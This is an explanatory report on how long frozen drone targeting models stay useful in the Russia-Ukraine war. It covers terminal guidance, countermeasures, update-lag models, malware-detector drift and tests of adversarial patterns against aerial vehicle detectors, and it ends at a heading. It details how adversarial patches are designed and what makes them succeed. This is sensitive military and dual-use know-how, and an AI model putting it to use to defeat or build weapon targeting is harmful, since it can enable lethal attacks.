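# Enemy countermeasures and how long a fixed drone targeting model stays useful

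## What a fixed targeting model does and how it can be defeated

Many attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry a small computer that can steer them onto a target using camera images alone. Some of these computers run a recognition model, a neural network that finds objects in an image and classifies them, for example as trucks, tanks or people. The model is called frozen because its parameters, the internal numbers set during training, stay fixed on the drone until someone installs a new version. Meanwhile, the opponent can repaint vehicles, put out dummies or change the signals in the air. Anything the opponent does to make the drone miss, ignore or mistake a target is a countermeasure. A version's shelf life is the time from its installation on drones until countermeasures reduce its performance below what its users accept.

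### Why the computer sits on the drone

The most common drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the nose camera. Jamming, which drowns a radio or satellite-navigation signal in stronger interference, cuts that link near the target. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Larger transmitters disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and hills and buildings also block the signal.

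A drone flying at 20 metres a second (an illustrative speed) needs 10 to 15 seconds to get from the edge of such a bubble to the vehicle at its centre. Without onboard guidance, nothing is steering it on the way. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds even when the link is intact, and a truck doing 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

The remedy is terminal guidance, in which software takes over the final approach. Ukrainian makers usually call it last-mile navigation or targeting. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. That is well outside a 300-metre jamming bubble, so the handover can happen while the pilot still has a picture. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, also has a cruise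 mode that needs no vision. It holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed a jammed area and the pilot can see again.

### From picture to steering command

CSIS divides automatic target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. Detection scans the picture for anything of interest. Classification identifies the most likely type of each object. Tracking follows the object from frame to frame and estimates where it is heading.

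A video frame is a grid of numbers, one or several for each pixel. The network combines those numbers with its parameters, layer after layer, and outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for every class. It is a function f(x; θ), where x is the image and θ is the full set of parameters. Many networks do detection and classification in a single pass. A box might score 0.82 for "truck" and 0.11 for "tank". The software discards every box whose best score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more half-hidden vehicles but also lets in more bushes and rubble.

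Tracking has to link the boxes from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, a 15-second approach produces 450 images, and the software must identify the patch that shows the same truck in each one. Meanwhile, a flight controller turns the truck's position in the image into motor commands. In the module that The Fourth Law's staff demonstrated to CSIS, one algorithm tracks the target, another handles the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

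An error at any stage can waste the drone. If detection fails, there is nothing to classify, and a wrong class can send the drone after the wrong object or make it skip the right one. Tracking can also fail after detection and classification have succeeded. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites footage published in January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

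### Target lock and recognition

Target lock is software that follows an object a human has selected, whether or not the software can classify it. In its simplest form, it stores the patch of pixels the pilot marked and looks for the closest match in the next frame. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* likens it to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. This matching can fail when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind a line of trees, because the pixels change. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, says his software keeps its lock in such places because it recognises the target instead of matching a patch.

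This difference affects how long each system stays useful. A plain pixel lock contains no learned description of a tank, so a new paint scheme cannot make it outdated. The pilot can still choose a dummy, and smoke or shadow can still break the lock, but those problems existed when the software was written. A recognition model can become outdated because it relies on a learned description. Products like Azhnyuk's fall between the two, because a human picks the object and a trained network helps track it.

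A recognition model can also choose the target. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, uses a pretrained model. Its maker told CSIS that it finds infantry, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, and locks onto them from a kilometre away. Its classes also include civilian cars and minivans. A class label doesn't show which side the object belongs to. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a human, but that the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

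### What is common in late 2026

The Kyiv Independent called target lock "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. NPR watched a demonstration of it in a field outside Kyiv for its October 2026 report. A pilot selected a moving car, a red flash confirmed the lock, and he let go of the stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The company's test chief said that humans select the targets.

It is harder to establish how many drones have such equipment. In *Smart weapons*, an August 2026 statement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in combat use, more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, and 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace for weapons technology. These figures count products and firms, not individual drones. The ministry aims to equip every front-line drone, so it has evidently not done so yet. By CSIS's figures,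 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones built that year.

Software that recognises targets and proposes them to a human is spreading. A soldier quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, says the software can put a square on a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot sees it. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The two may have been talking about different cameras, and ZIR's maker was claiming a range of a kilometre at about the time of the manufacturer's statement, so the comparison suggests that recognition range is increasing but doesn't show by how much.

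Drones that choose and attack targets with no human decision are only beginning to appear. In June 2026, New Scientist carried an account by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, of a trial about two years earlier. According to the retelling in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), the drones flew into a set area near Bakhmut, lost contact with their operators, searched for targets and attacked on their own; the developers say destroyed equipment and dead soldiers were found there afterwards. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), which draws on the same article, says only that the drones may have killed people. The drones were not widely adopted afterwards. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of a Russian drone, flying in test groups of two to six, that selected its own targets and needed no operator's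 approval to strike.

Ukrainian officials say a human makes the final decision on the target and the strike, according to the ministry's August statement as reported in ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*. But developers told Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) that autonomous weapons are getting closer. A countermeasure against a targeting model becomes more valuable to the enemy as the model does more of the target selection.

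### How much guidance helps

Terminal guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, according to CSIS. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the share rose from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade that uses his products, but he called the figure preliminary.

Both numbers rest largely on claims by people who make or use the equipment, and they are probably less independent than they look, because Azhnyuk was also among the people CSIS interviewed. Neither comes with a description of a trial that specifies the targets, the weather, the amount of jamming or who flew. The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot used for comparison. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. The improvement is therefore at least about fivefold over the average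 pilot, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times over a very good one. "Success" is also loosely defined, since the drone is likely to hit the tank or trench somewhere, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

Some people in the trade disagree. The manufacturer who complained about the cameras said in May 2025, after almost two years of testing machine vision, that it was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones.

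A large gain from guidance is still plausible, because a drone that keeps steering after it loses its link will hit more often than one that does not. But the reported gain is for guidance as a whole, and nobody has published how much of it comes from a trained model's ability to recognise objects. Any part that comes from continuing to steer despite jamming would remain even if the enemy repainted the targets.

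### How a model learns, and why it then stops

A recognition model learns from labelled images, pictures on which someone has drawn a box around each object and noted its class. Training shows the network an image, measures how far its output is from the label, nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Formally, it looks for the θ that minimises the average error over N examples,

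(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for image xᵢ. Nothing in that formula refers to images outside the collection. If the enemy's trucks start to look different, the average stays as low as ever and the model gets worse anyway. Engineers call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use a distribution shift.

A targeting model therefore depends heavily on the images collected to train and test it. Avengers, a team inside Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote common rules for the volunteers and companies who label its footage, covering factors such as resolution and season. It also keeps a separate validation set of images used only for testing. CSIS reports that, for a given Russian tank, this set includes images of it in other colours, under camouflage, in a bush and behind an anti-drone net. The American company Enabled Intelligence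 has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its training library, according to Сизов. More footage does not solve every problem, however, because most of Ukraine's comes from cheap analogue cameras, as Bondar points out.

Once the model is on the drone, it stops learning, because the guidance computer evaluates f but does not adjust θ. Adjusting θ there would hardly help, since learning from a mistake requires the correct answer, and nothing on board can supply it after a failed attack. The drone has usually been destroyed by then as well. Given the same image, every drone with that version will produce the same output, so a trick that works once can work against every copy. CSIS describes systems that learn from each operation, but explains that this happens when engineers retrain the model on new footage and send out a new version.

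### What a frozen model can still do

A model with fixed parameters can still recognise objects in images that differ from those it was trained on. A network trained on images of trucks in snow and mud, from above and from the side, will usually recognise a truck from a new angle. Without this ability, called generalisation, a frozen model would not be worth using. Generalisation weakens gradually as new images differ more from the training images, and no one can predict exactly where it will fail.

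New input can help a targeting model even when its parameters are fixed. In a test in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent attended, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, whose software used them to find the same car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it then corrected itself and reached the target without anyone touching the controls or the model. The rain was a distribution shift that cleared up by itself, unlike one caused by enemy paint.

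Adding a thermal camera can also help expose decoys. The one on the American Skydio X10D reconnaissance drone lets operators judge whether a vehicle has been running recently or is abandoned. A dummy with no engine wouldn't show an engine's heat unless someone warmed it. The extra camera adds expense and weight, and a separate model must be trained on its images.

If no box scores above the threshold, the software can also ask the pilot to decide, or hold off. NV, a Ukrainian news site, describes a gun turret on a ground robot that combines optical and thermal cameras with neural networks and needs a human only to authorise firing. An FPV drone can ask its pilot only while the link works, so the pilot can't check a doubtful identification inside the jammed zone, where a second opinion would be most needed.

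### Four ways to defeat it

Camouflage changes how a real target looks. A net draped over a truck breaks up its outline, and the model's detection step may then produce no box, even though the camera is working properly. A related trick is the adversarial pattern, which is computed or chosen to make a recognition model err even if people can easily see the object. Some observers have wondered whether the stripes on certain Russian trucks were meant as adversarial patterns.

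A decoy is a false target built to pass for a real one, such as an inflatable tank. The software correctly detects an object but misclassifies it as a tank. Decoys also fool human pilots, so target lock offers no protection. CSIS says AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists both among the most pressing difficulties for that software. Both statements can be true if the software handles the tricks in its training data but makes mistakes on newer ones.

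Jamming disrupts radio receivers without altering the camera's image. A jammer on a tank, for example, can cut off the pilot's video when the drone is 250 metres from impact. Terminal guidance is designed to overcome this loss of video. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, and the drone may then never get close enough to use its camera.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. A false satellite-navigation signal might shift the drone's estimate of its own position ten kilometres north, and the autopilot will then fly to the wrong place. One defence is to compare the ground below with stored maps, which some Ukrainian drones already do, according to ForUA.

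Updating the recognition model's parameters can help against camouflage and decoys, but not against a blocked video link or false position data, which require different radios, antennas or navigation software. A drone can therefore become outdated while its targeting model still works well.

### Measuring the race

The countermeasure delay is the time from a model version's arrival on drones until the opponent fields something that works against it. Shelf life is normally longer, because a countermeasure such as netting over trucks has to spread before the model stops being useful across the whole front. The update lag is the time from a countermeasure's first appearance until a corrected version is on the drones. It includes noticing the problem, collecting images, retraining, installation and any testing the makers and the army require. That testing can include regression tests, which check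 whether a change has broken something that worked before, and certification, which is formal approval, based on test evidence, to use a given version under stated conditions.

Suppose the opponent fields a working countermeasure on day 30, the old version becomes unacceptable on day 50, and the correction takes 35 days from the countermeasure's first appearance. The new version arrives on day 65, so the drones fly for 15 days with a model their users no longer trust. Cutting two weeks of testing would reduce that gap to one day, but the new version could go out with an undetected fault.

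## Theory: why a fixed model loses value against an opponent who adapts

Some distribution shifts happen without enemy action, for example when snow falls or a manufacturer fits a new camera, while the enemy creates others to defeat the model. Shifts the enemy creates tend to do more damage, and research done mostly outside the military has explained why.

### Natural and deliberate shift

Object detectors for aerial images lose accuracy when used in a new part of the world, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026). Weather also affects detectors, and *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides a dataset of aerial images under six kinds of simulated weather so that researchers can measure this effect while keeping the type of image the same.

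Weather changes independently of its effect on the model, so some of the losses and gains average out over a year. Snow may hide one truck and make another stand out, and it melts in spring. The model's maker can also collect winter images before winter comes. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a mathematical study of training for changed conditions, points out that real shifts are often not in the worst-case direction.

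An opponent looks for changes that make the model fail and keeps using the ones that work. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of malicious software, described deliberate attacks on a classifier as "artificially induced worst-case concept drift". Concept drift is the usual name for a distribution shift that develops over time. Ordinary test scores also predict performance less reliably under attack than under natural changes. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared many language models on natural and adversarial changes to their test data. Models with better ordinary scores generally did better on both, but results varied much more around that trend under adversarial changes.

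*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) explains that an opponent can break two assumptions behind the usual accuracy figure: that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that they are independent of one another. New paint breaks the first assumption, and repeatedly using paint that has worked breaks the second.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate r of 2 percent on ordinary images. An attacker who submits ordinary images one by one needs 1/r, or 50, attempts on average to find a mistake, and can then submit that same image every time. Over m attempts the error rate becomes

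r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m,

which is 99.5 percent for m = 10,000. To hold it to 5 percent, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. For any r above zero, r̃ approaches 100 percent as m grows, so the damage increases with the time a fixed classifier stays in service. Adversarial training, in which makers train a model on deliberately difficult examples, does not solve this, because some mistake always remains for the attacker to repeat.

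Goodfellow recommended research on models that keep changing after deployment. He explained that developers freeze models because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model, whereas engineers can test a fixed model thoroughly before release.

His calculation is a worst case for a drone maker, since it assumes that the attacker can easily make repeated attempts and see the results. Goodfellow gave the example of someone trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, who has little chance to experiment because each failed attempt risks arrest. If the intruder can buy the same system and practise at home, that protection largely disappears. Similarly, an army that must risk losing trucks to test paint schemes has little chance to experiment, but one that has captured a working drone can practise safely. Even then, a painted truck looks different from every angle, so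 the army can't reproduce the model's mistake as exactly as someone resubmitting a digital image can.

### The contest as alternating moves

Suppose the two sides take turns. A new model version arrives, and a share p of the drones hit their targets. After the countermeasure delay C, the opponent fields an effective countermeasure, and the hit rate drops to q. After the update lag U, a corrected version restores the hit rate to p, and the cycle repeats.

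Each cycle lasts C + U, with C at the higher rate and U at the lower one. If the army launches drones at a steady pace, the average hit rate is

(C × p + U × q) / (C + U) = p − (p − q) × U / (C + U).

The fraction U / (C + U) is the share of time the countermeasure works, and p − q is the loss during that time. Usually q is well above zero, because a pilot can still steer some drones onto their targets when recognition fails.

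The following illustrative figures, which are not measurements, use p = 0.7, q = 0.3 and C = 6 weeks.

| Update lag U | Share of time the countermeasure works | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 81% | 0.38 |
| 8 weeks | 57% | 0.47 |
| 1 week | 14% | 0.64 |
| 1 day | 2% | 0.69 |

Cutting the lag from eight weeks to one adds 17 percentage points to the average. A further sevenfold cut, to one day, adds only five, and an instant update would add one more. The gains shrink because the average cannot exceed p, and with a one-week lag the drones already operate at p six-sevenths of the time.

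Each day saved is still worth more when the lag is short. Cutting a day adds about 0.7 points at a lag of one week, compared with 0.03 points at a lag of 26 weeks. But the last few days are probably the hardest to remove, and some of them may be testing time. If a maker cuts the lag from one week to one day by skipping tests, and the resulting faults lower p from 0.70 to 0.65, the average is 0.64, the same as with the slower, tested versions.

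The average depends only on the ratio of U to C. If both sides become twice as fast, it stays the same, although both now work harder. Slow detection of a problem adds to U. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) criticises judging shift detection tools only by their accuracy and ignoring how long they take to reach a decision.

Security researchers use a related model called FlipIt, in which an attacker and a defender each try to hold a resource for as long as possible. Only one can hold it at a time, and either can seize it with a single move. In the periodic version in *BG-FlipIn* (2025), both move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves every week and the attacker every six weeks, the attacker keeps the resource for an average of half a week after each move, or one-twelfth of the time. With the hit rates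 used above, the average would be 0.67. Scheduled weekly updates therefore do better than a one-week reaction time, because nobody has to notice the countermeasure first. But in FlipIt every move succeeds, whereas retraining a targeting model can correct for a new trick only if its makers already have images of it.

### What the formula leaves out

A countermeasure reaches vehicles gradually, so the average hit rate stays higher than if every vehicle got it at once. If it spreads across the front at a steady rate over four weeks, a one-week lag gives an average hit rate of 0.69 instead of 0.64, because only a quarter of the targets have the countermeasure when the new version arrives. With an eight-week lag, the average is 0.53 instead of 0.47. The simple formula assumes that the hit rate falls from p to q in a single step. If users' minimum lies between the two, the formula therefore gives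 a shelf life of exactly C, while gradual spread makes it longer.

Updates also spread gradually. Suppose units use up their drones with the old version at an even pace over four weeks. With a one-week lag, the average then falls from 0.64 to 0.53. A maker who delivers a correction within a week can therefore lose much of the benefit if nobody installs it on the drones already in storage.

The opponent may also prepare several changes in advance and release them one at a time. If that shortens C from six weeks to one, a one-week lag gives an average of only 0.50, and the maker must cut the lag to about a day to get back to 0.65. The maker can also prepare by training the model on likely disguises before they appear.

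The formula omits cost. An army may decide against netting every truck if the nets cost more than the vehicles they would save, and then the drop to q never happens for most targets. A cheap decoy may be worthwhile even if it fools only one drone in ten.

### When a frozen model lasts

A fixed model can stay useful for a long time if the opponent is slow to respond. An example from before machine learning is the Second World War contest between Allied aircraft and the German submarines that crossed the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. The aircraft searched for the submarines with radar. The Germans installed receivers that warned of the radar, the Allies brought in a new radar, and the Germans eventually built a receiver that could detect it. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, McCue's 1990 study, attributes long useful lives mainly to delay. New equipment came into service so slowly that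 even "an inherently defeatable device could have a useful career". While it was in use, the other side had to realise that it existed, argue about what it was and introduce a counter.

McCue quotes the American admiral Ernest King, who concluded in 1945 that the side that countered quickly had "a decided advantage". But McCue rates maximum submergence, keeping the U-boats underwater as much as possible, as the most effective German innovation, ahead of any receiver. It did not require precise knowledge of the enemy's radar. Similarly, keeping a truck in a garage hides it from a camera, and updating the targeting model will not reveal it.

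A model also stays useful for longer if the countermeasure does little harm, so that q remains close to p. Its makers can train it to handle difficult conditions, but they may have to give up some ordinary performance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* analyses a method that prepares for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. This preparation helps if the adversary shifts conditions in that direction, but otherwise any loss of ordinary performance is unnecessary.

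Suppose tougher training lowers p from 0.70 to 0.65 but raises q from 0.3 to 0.5. If C stays at six weeks and the lag is eight weeks, the average rises from 0.47 to 0.56. With a one-week lag, it falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. The two approaches break even at a lag of a week and a half, so tougher training helps most when the maker updates slowly.

### Malware detectors as a measured case

No public records of a targeting model's hit rate from month to month exist that are comparable to those researchers have for malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless. Malware authors keep rewriting their programs to escape detection, and dated archives let researchers train a detector on one year's programs and test it on the next year's.

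Pendlebury and colleagues trained two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on Android apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next two years. The full dataset contained 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detectors averaged 0.58 and 0.32 over the 24 months. When the researchers instead mixed apps from all three years at random for training and testing, the scores were 0.91 and 0.83. A maker who tests a targeting model on images drawn at random from the training collection risks a similar overestimate.

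Retraining every month on all new apps raised the scores to 0.82 and 0.68 but required 71,988 labelled apps. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so labelling enough for two years of updates would take about 900 days. Labelling only the 1 percent of apps the detector was least certain about (709 apps) still gave scores of 0.71 and 0.46. Labelling the least certain 10 percent gave 0.80 and 0.66, close to the result for the full set.

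*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) confirms the decay over longer periods, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. The best detector trained on 2013–14 scored 97 out of 100 on new apps from the same period, 59 on apps from 2016–17 and 47 on those from 2018–25, with large differences between years. The share of malware it missed rose from 2 percent to 51 and then 64 percent. False alarms stayed below 3 percent throughout, so tracking them alone would not have revealed the decline.

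The rate of decay varies widely. *MalFlows* (2025) recommends retraining only after about four years of use. The detectors in *TIF* (2025) were trained to rely on features that stay stable over time. Throughout their first year, they performed almost as well as detectors retrained monthly, without needing any new labels. In the formula, this keeps q near p.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed malware detectors with regularly retrained ones. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the fixed detector caught 57 percent of Windows malware and the retrained one caught 87 percent. The gap was smaller on Android, where the fixed detector caught 72 to 75 percent and the retrained one 82 to 83 percent. Labelling a well-chosen tenth of the new Windows programs was enough for the retrained detector to catch 85 percent.

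Some updates made detection worse. A detector trained on its own labels for new programs caught at most 52 percent of the Windows malware, less than the fixed detector did. Some methods for selecting which new programs experts would label also did worse than the fixed detector when the experts labelled only 1 percent of them. Updating on new data therefore helps only if enough of it is correctly labelled.

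Updating at every opportunity may be unnecessary. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify Android malware into families. One type of neural network had an average accuracy of 0.82 without retraining and 0.97 when retrained on every batch of 50 programs. Retraining only when the data had visibly changed gave 0.95 and required less than half as many new models. These accuracies are optimistic because the researchers tuned the models on the test data, but they did so for all three approaches.

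Even a successful update can make a model miss things it used to catch. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) found that up to 3–6 percent of the malware a detector had previously caught escaped it after an update. The formula assumes that every new version fully restores p, so it leaves out this loss. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

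### How far the comparison carries

Like malware detectors, targeting models are trained classifiers that makers distribute in many copies, and they face people who gain from their mistakes. These shared features matter most to the theory, so it is reasonable to expect a targeting model to lose value without updates and to recover much of it from a modest number of well-chosen new examples.

The countermeasure delay should be longer for a targeting model than for a malware detector, for two reasons. *Trident* (2026) notes that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools to find out whether a change works before they release it. An army usually has no such way to test changes against the enemy's drones. The second reason is that copying altered software costs almost nothing, whereas someone has to paint each truck. A tank is also harder to disguise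 than a program because it still needs its gun and tracks, which should limit the drop to q.

Other differences favour the detectors. Their makers can collect thousands of new programs a month and send corrections over the internet. A drone maker may have only blurred video of a failed attack, and someone may have to update the drones at the front by hand.

Not all of the measured decay comes from evasion. Haque and colleagues list changes in Android and in developers' habits among the causes, alongside malware authors' tactics. Harmless apps change too, although *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* reports that this typically has little effect on detectors. New malware may also look different because its authors wanted it to do something new. The scores therefore measure natural and deliberate shift together, and they cannot be used to set C or q for a drone.

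## Experiments: camouflage, patterns and decoys against recognition models

Malware archives show how detectors age, but not how much a new paint scheme would reduce a drone's ability to recognize targets. To measure that, researchers put patterns on vehicles, photograph them from above and count how many a detector still finds. These experiments measure the part of the drop from p to q that comes from recognition. The drop can be almost total in tests on a computer, but outdoors it has ranged from large to none.

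### How researchers make and test a pattern

To make an adversarial pattern, researchers reverse the training procedure: they keep the parameters θ fixed and adjust the pattern δ until the errors grow. In principle, they look for the δ that maximises

(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ + δ is image i with the pattern added. They average over many images because a pattern that works in only one photograph is of no use on a moving truck. In this form the calculation requires a copy of the model, and most researchers assume that the attacker has one.

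In a digital test, researchers paste the pattern into existing photographs. In a simulated test, they render the vehicle and the pattern together in a virtual landscape. In a physical test, they print the pattern, attach it to the vehicle and photograph it, so the printer, the sunlight and the camera all alter how the pattern appears in the image the detector receives.

Any sheet of paper on a roof hides part of the vehicle, whatever is printed on it, so a careful experiment also tests an ordinary or random pattern of the same size as a control. Only the difference between the two results comes from the adversarial design.

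### From the screen to the roof

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in the Californian desert for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The researchers fixed printed patterns to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up. They tested the patterns against four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, three of which they had trained further on satellite or aerial images.

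Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used another common detector, YOLOv3, trained on overhead images of cars. They put patterns on or around three real cars and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up in a side street and about 60 metres up in a car park.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital tests on the same type of detector, but its outdoor results are the ones Du and colleagues published in 2021. The two papers therefore report the same outdoor experiment.

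Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of these studies, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed a roof pattern that a printer could reproduce and tested it on four detectors in simulated images taken from 19 to 63 metres. They then printed it, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match.

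The digital tests in the table use mean average precision (mAP), a score that goes up when a detector finds real objects and down when it raises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100 percent.

| Experiment | No pattern | Adversarial pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, digital, on the roof | mAP 56% | mAP 6% | mAP 20% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, digital, drone images | mAP 71% | mAP 2% | mAP 71% |
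| Hartnett and colleagues, real Jeep | detected | no effect in any frame | none |
| Du and colleagues, real cars, on the roof | confidence taken as 100% | 20–75% of that confidence | none |
| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated, four detectors | all vehicles counted | 93–97% still found | 95–99% still found |
| Shrestha and colleagues, model vehicles | 21 of 21 found | 21 of 21 found | none |

In RAND's digital test, the pattern cut the detector's score from 71 to 2 percent, but average recall, which reflects how many real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 77 to 73 percent. The detector still found most vehicles, but the pattern filled the area it covered with false detections, so it worked more as a decoy than as camouflage. On a truck's roof such a decoy would achieve little, because a drone that steers towards the false detection still hits the truck.

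In Woo and Lee's test, the adversarial pattern cut the score by 50 points, but a random control pattern alone cut it by 36, from 56 to 20 percent. They attribute the damage mainly to the adversarial design. Their other measure, the detector's confidence that an object is present, is better evidence for this. It fell by 73 percent with the adversarial pattern and by 29 percent with the control.

The same problem affects the outdoor test on real cars, which had no control pattern. In the digital part of that study, random patterns reduced confidence by 29 percent in the side street and 51 percent in the car park, so some of the outdoor reduction probably came from covering the roof. A reduction also matters only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. A car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to about 0.67 with the smallest outdoor reduction and 0.18 with the largest. With a threshold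 of 0.5, the detector would miss the car only with the largest reduction.

Even so, this test produced a large effect on real cars, while RAND found none. Scale is a likely reason. Du and colleagues made their patterns from images of the two places where they later filmed. One of RAND's patterns came from satellite images in which it would have been almost 50 metres wide, but RAND printed it 1.2 metres wide. When the RAND researchers shrank a digital pattern by about a tenth, it stopped working. They had designed only one pattern to allow for changes of scale, so their result is better evidence about carelessly scaled patterns than about patterns in general.

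The test on model vehicles is too small to show whether the simulation's prediction was right. A pattern with a true success rate of 13.3 percent has a (1 − 0.133)²¹, or 5 percent, chance of failing 21 times in a row. Shrestha and colleagues can therefore rule out success rates above about 13 percent, but not the 12 percent that their simulation predicted. The only physical success was in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range.

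### What changes the result

Distance has the clearest effect. Besides the detectors, Shrestha and colleagues tested segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class and so trace a vehicle's outline. Their pattern made one of these, SegFormer-B0, lose 69 percent of vehicles seen from almost directly above at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. At greater distances, each pixel covers more ground and blends the pattern's details together.

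An attack drone that recognises its target from several hundred metres would see such a pattern as a blur. The details would become visible only near the end of the approach. At an illustrative speed of 20 metres a second, the drone would cover the last 30 metres in a second and a half. A stronger lens would make the details visible from further away.

Viewing angle matters almost as much. The same pattern succeeded in 29 percent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and never when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. A drone in a shallow dive sees more of a truck's side than of its roof. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) instead tests camouflage that covers the whole vehicle, both in a driving simulator, from ground level up to 60 degrees above the horizon, and on toy cars at 1:24 scale. An army using this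 method would have to repaint the truck instead of sticking something on top.

Light made less difference. In the simulation, success ranged from 11 percent in the evening to 17 percent in the morning. In the side street, the real white car kept 29 percent of its confidence score in the sun and 20 percent in the shade. It kept 75 percent in the sunny car park, but the camera was higher there and the pattern was different, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, results for a single car can vary widely.

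Poor image quality can lower a detector's score even without countermeasures. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated rain, snow, fog and other image changes reduced the score for cars without a pattern from 56 to 34 percent. For cars with a roof pattern, the score was 6 percent in clear images and 7 percent in altered ones, so the changes did not cancel the pattern's effect.

A pattern's effect also depends on the model it was designed against. SegFormer-B0, one of the two models that Shrestha and colleagues used to design their pattern, lost 15 percent of vehicles on average. SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family, lost 2 percent. But another segmentation model, which they had not used in the design, lost 60 percentage points more vehicles with the pattern than with the control. It is therefore hard to predict how well a pattern will work against a model it was not designed against.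 *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports success against detectors that were not used to design its camouflage.

This suggests that a drone maker may be able to defeat a pattern by switching to a different model, before anyone has collected pictures of the pattern. It is less clear whether retraining the same model would also work, because Shrestha and colleagues did not change the parameters of any model they attacked.

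Patterns are also less effective when they have to work on many vehicles. An unrestricted pattern fitted to one image made SegFormer-B0 miss 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. A pattern that had to work on every vehicle from every height made it miss 6.5 percent. Pictures in which a small square hides a whole car from a model may therefore show a pattern made only for that picture.

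### Camouflage for two audiences

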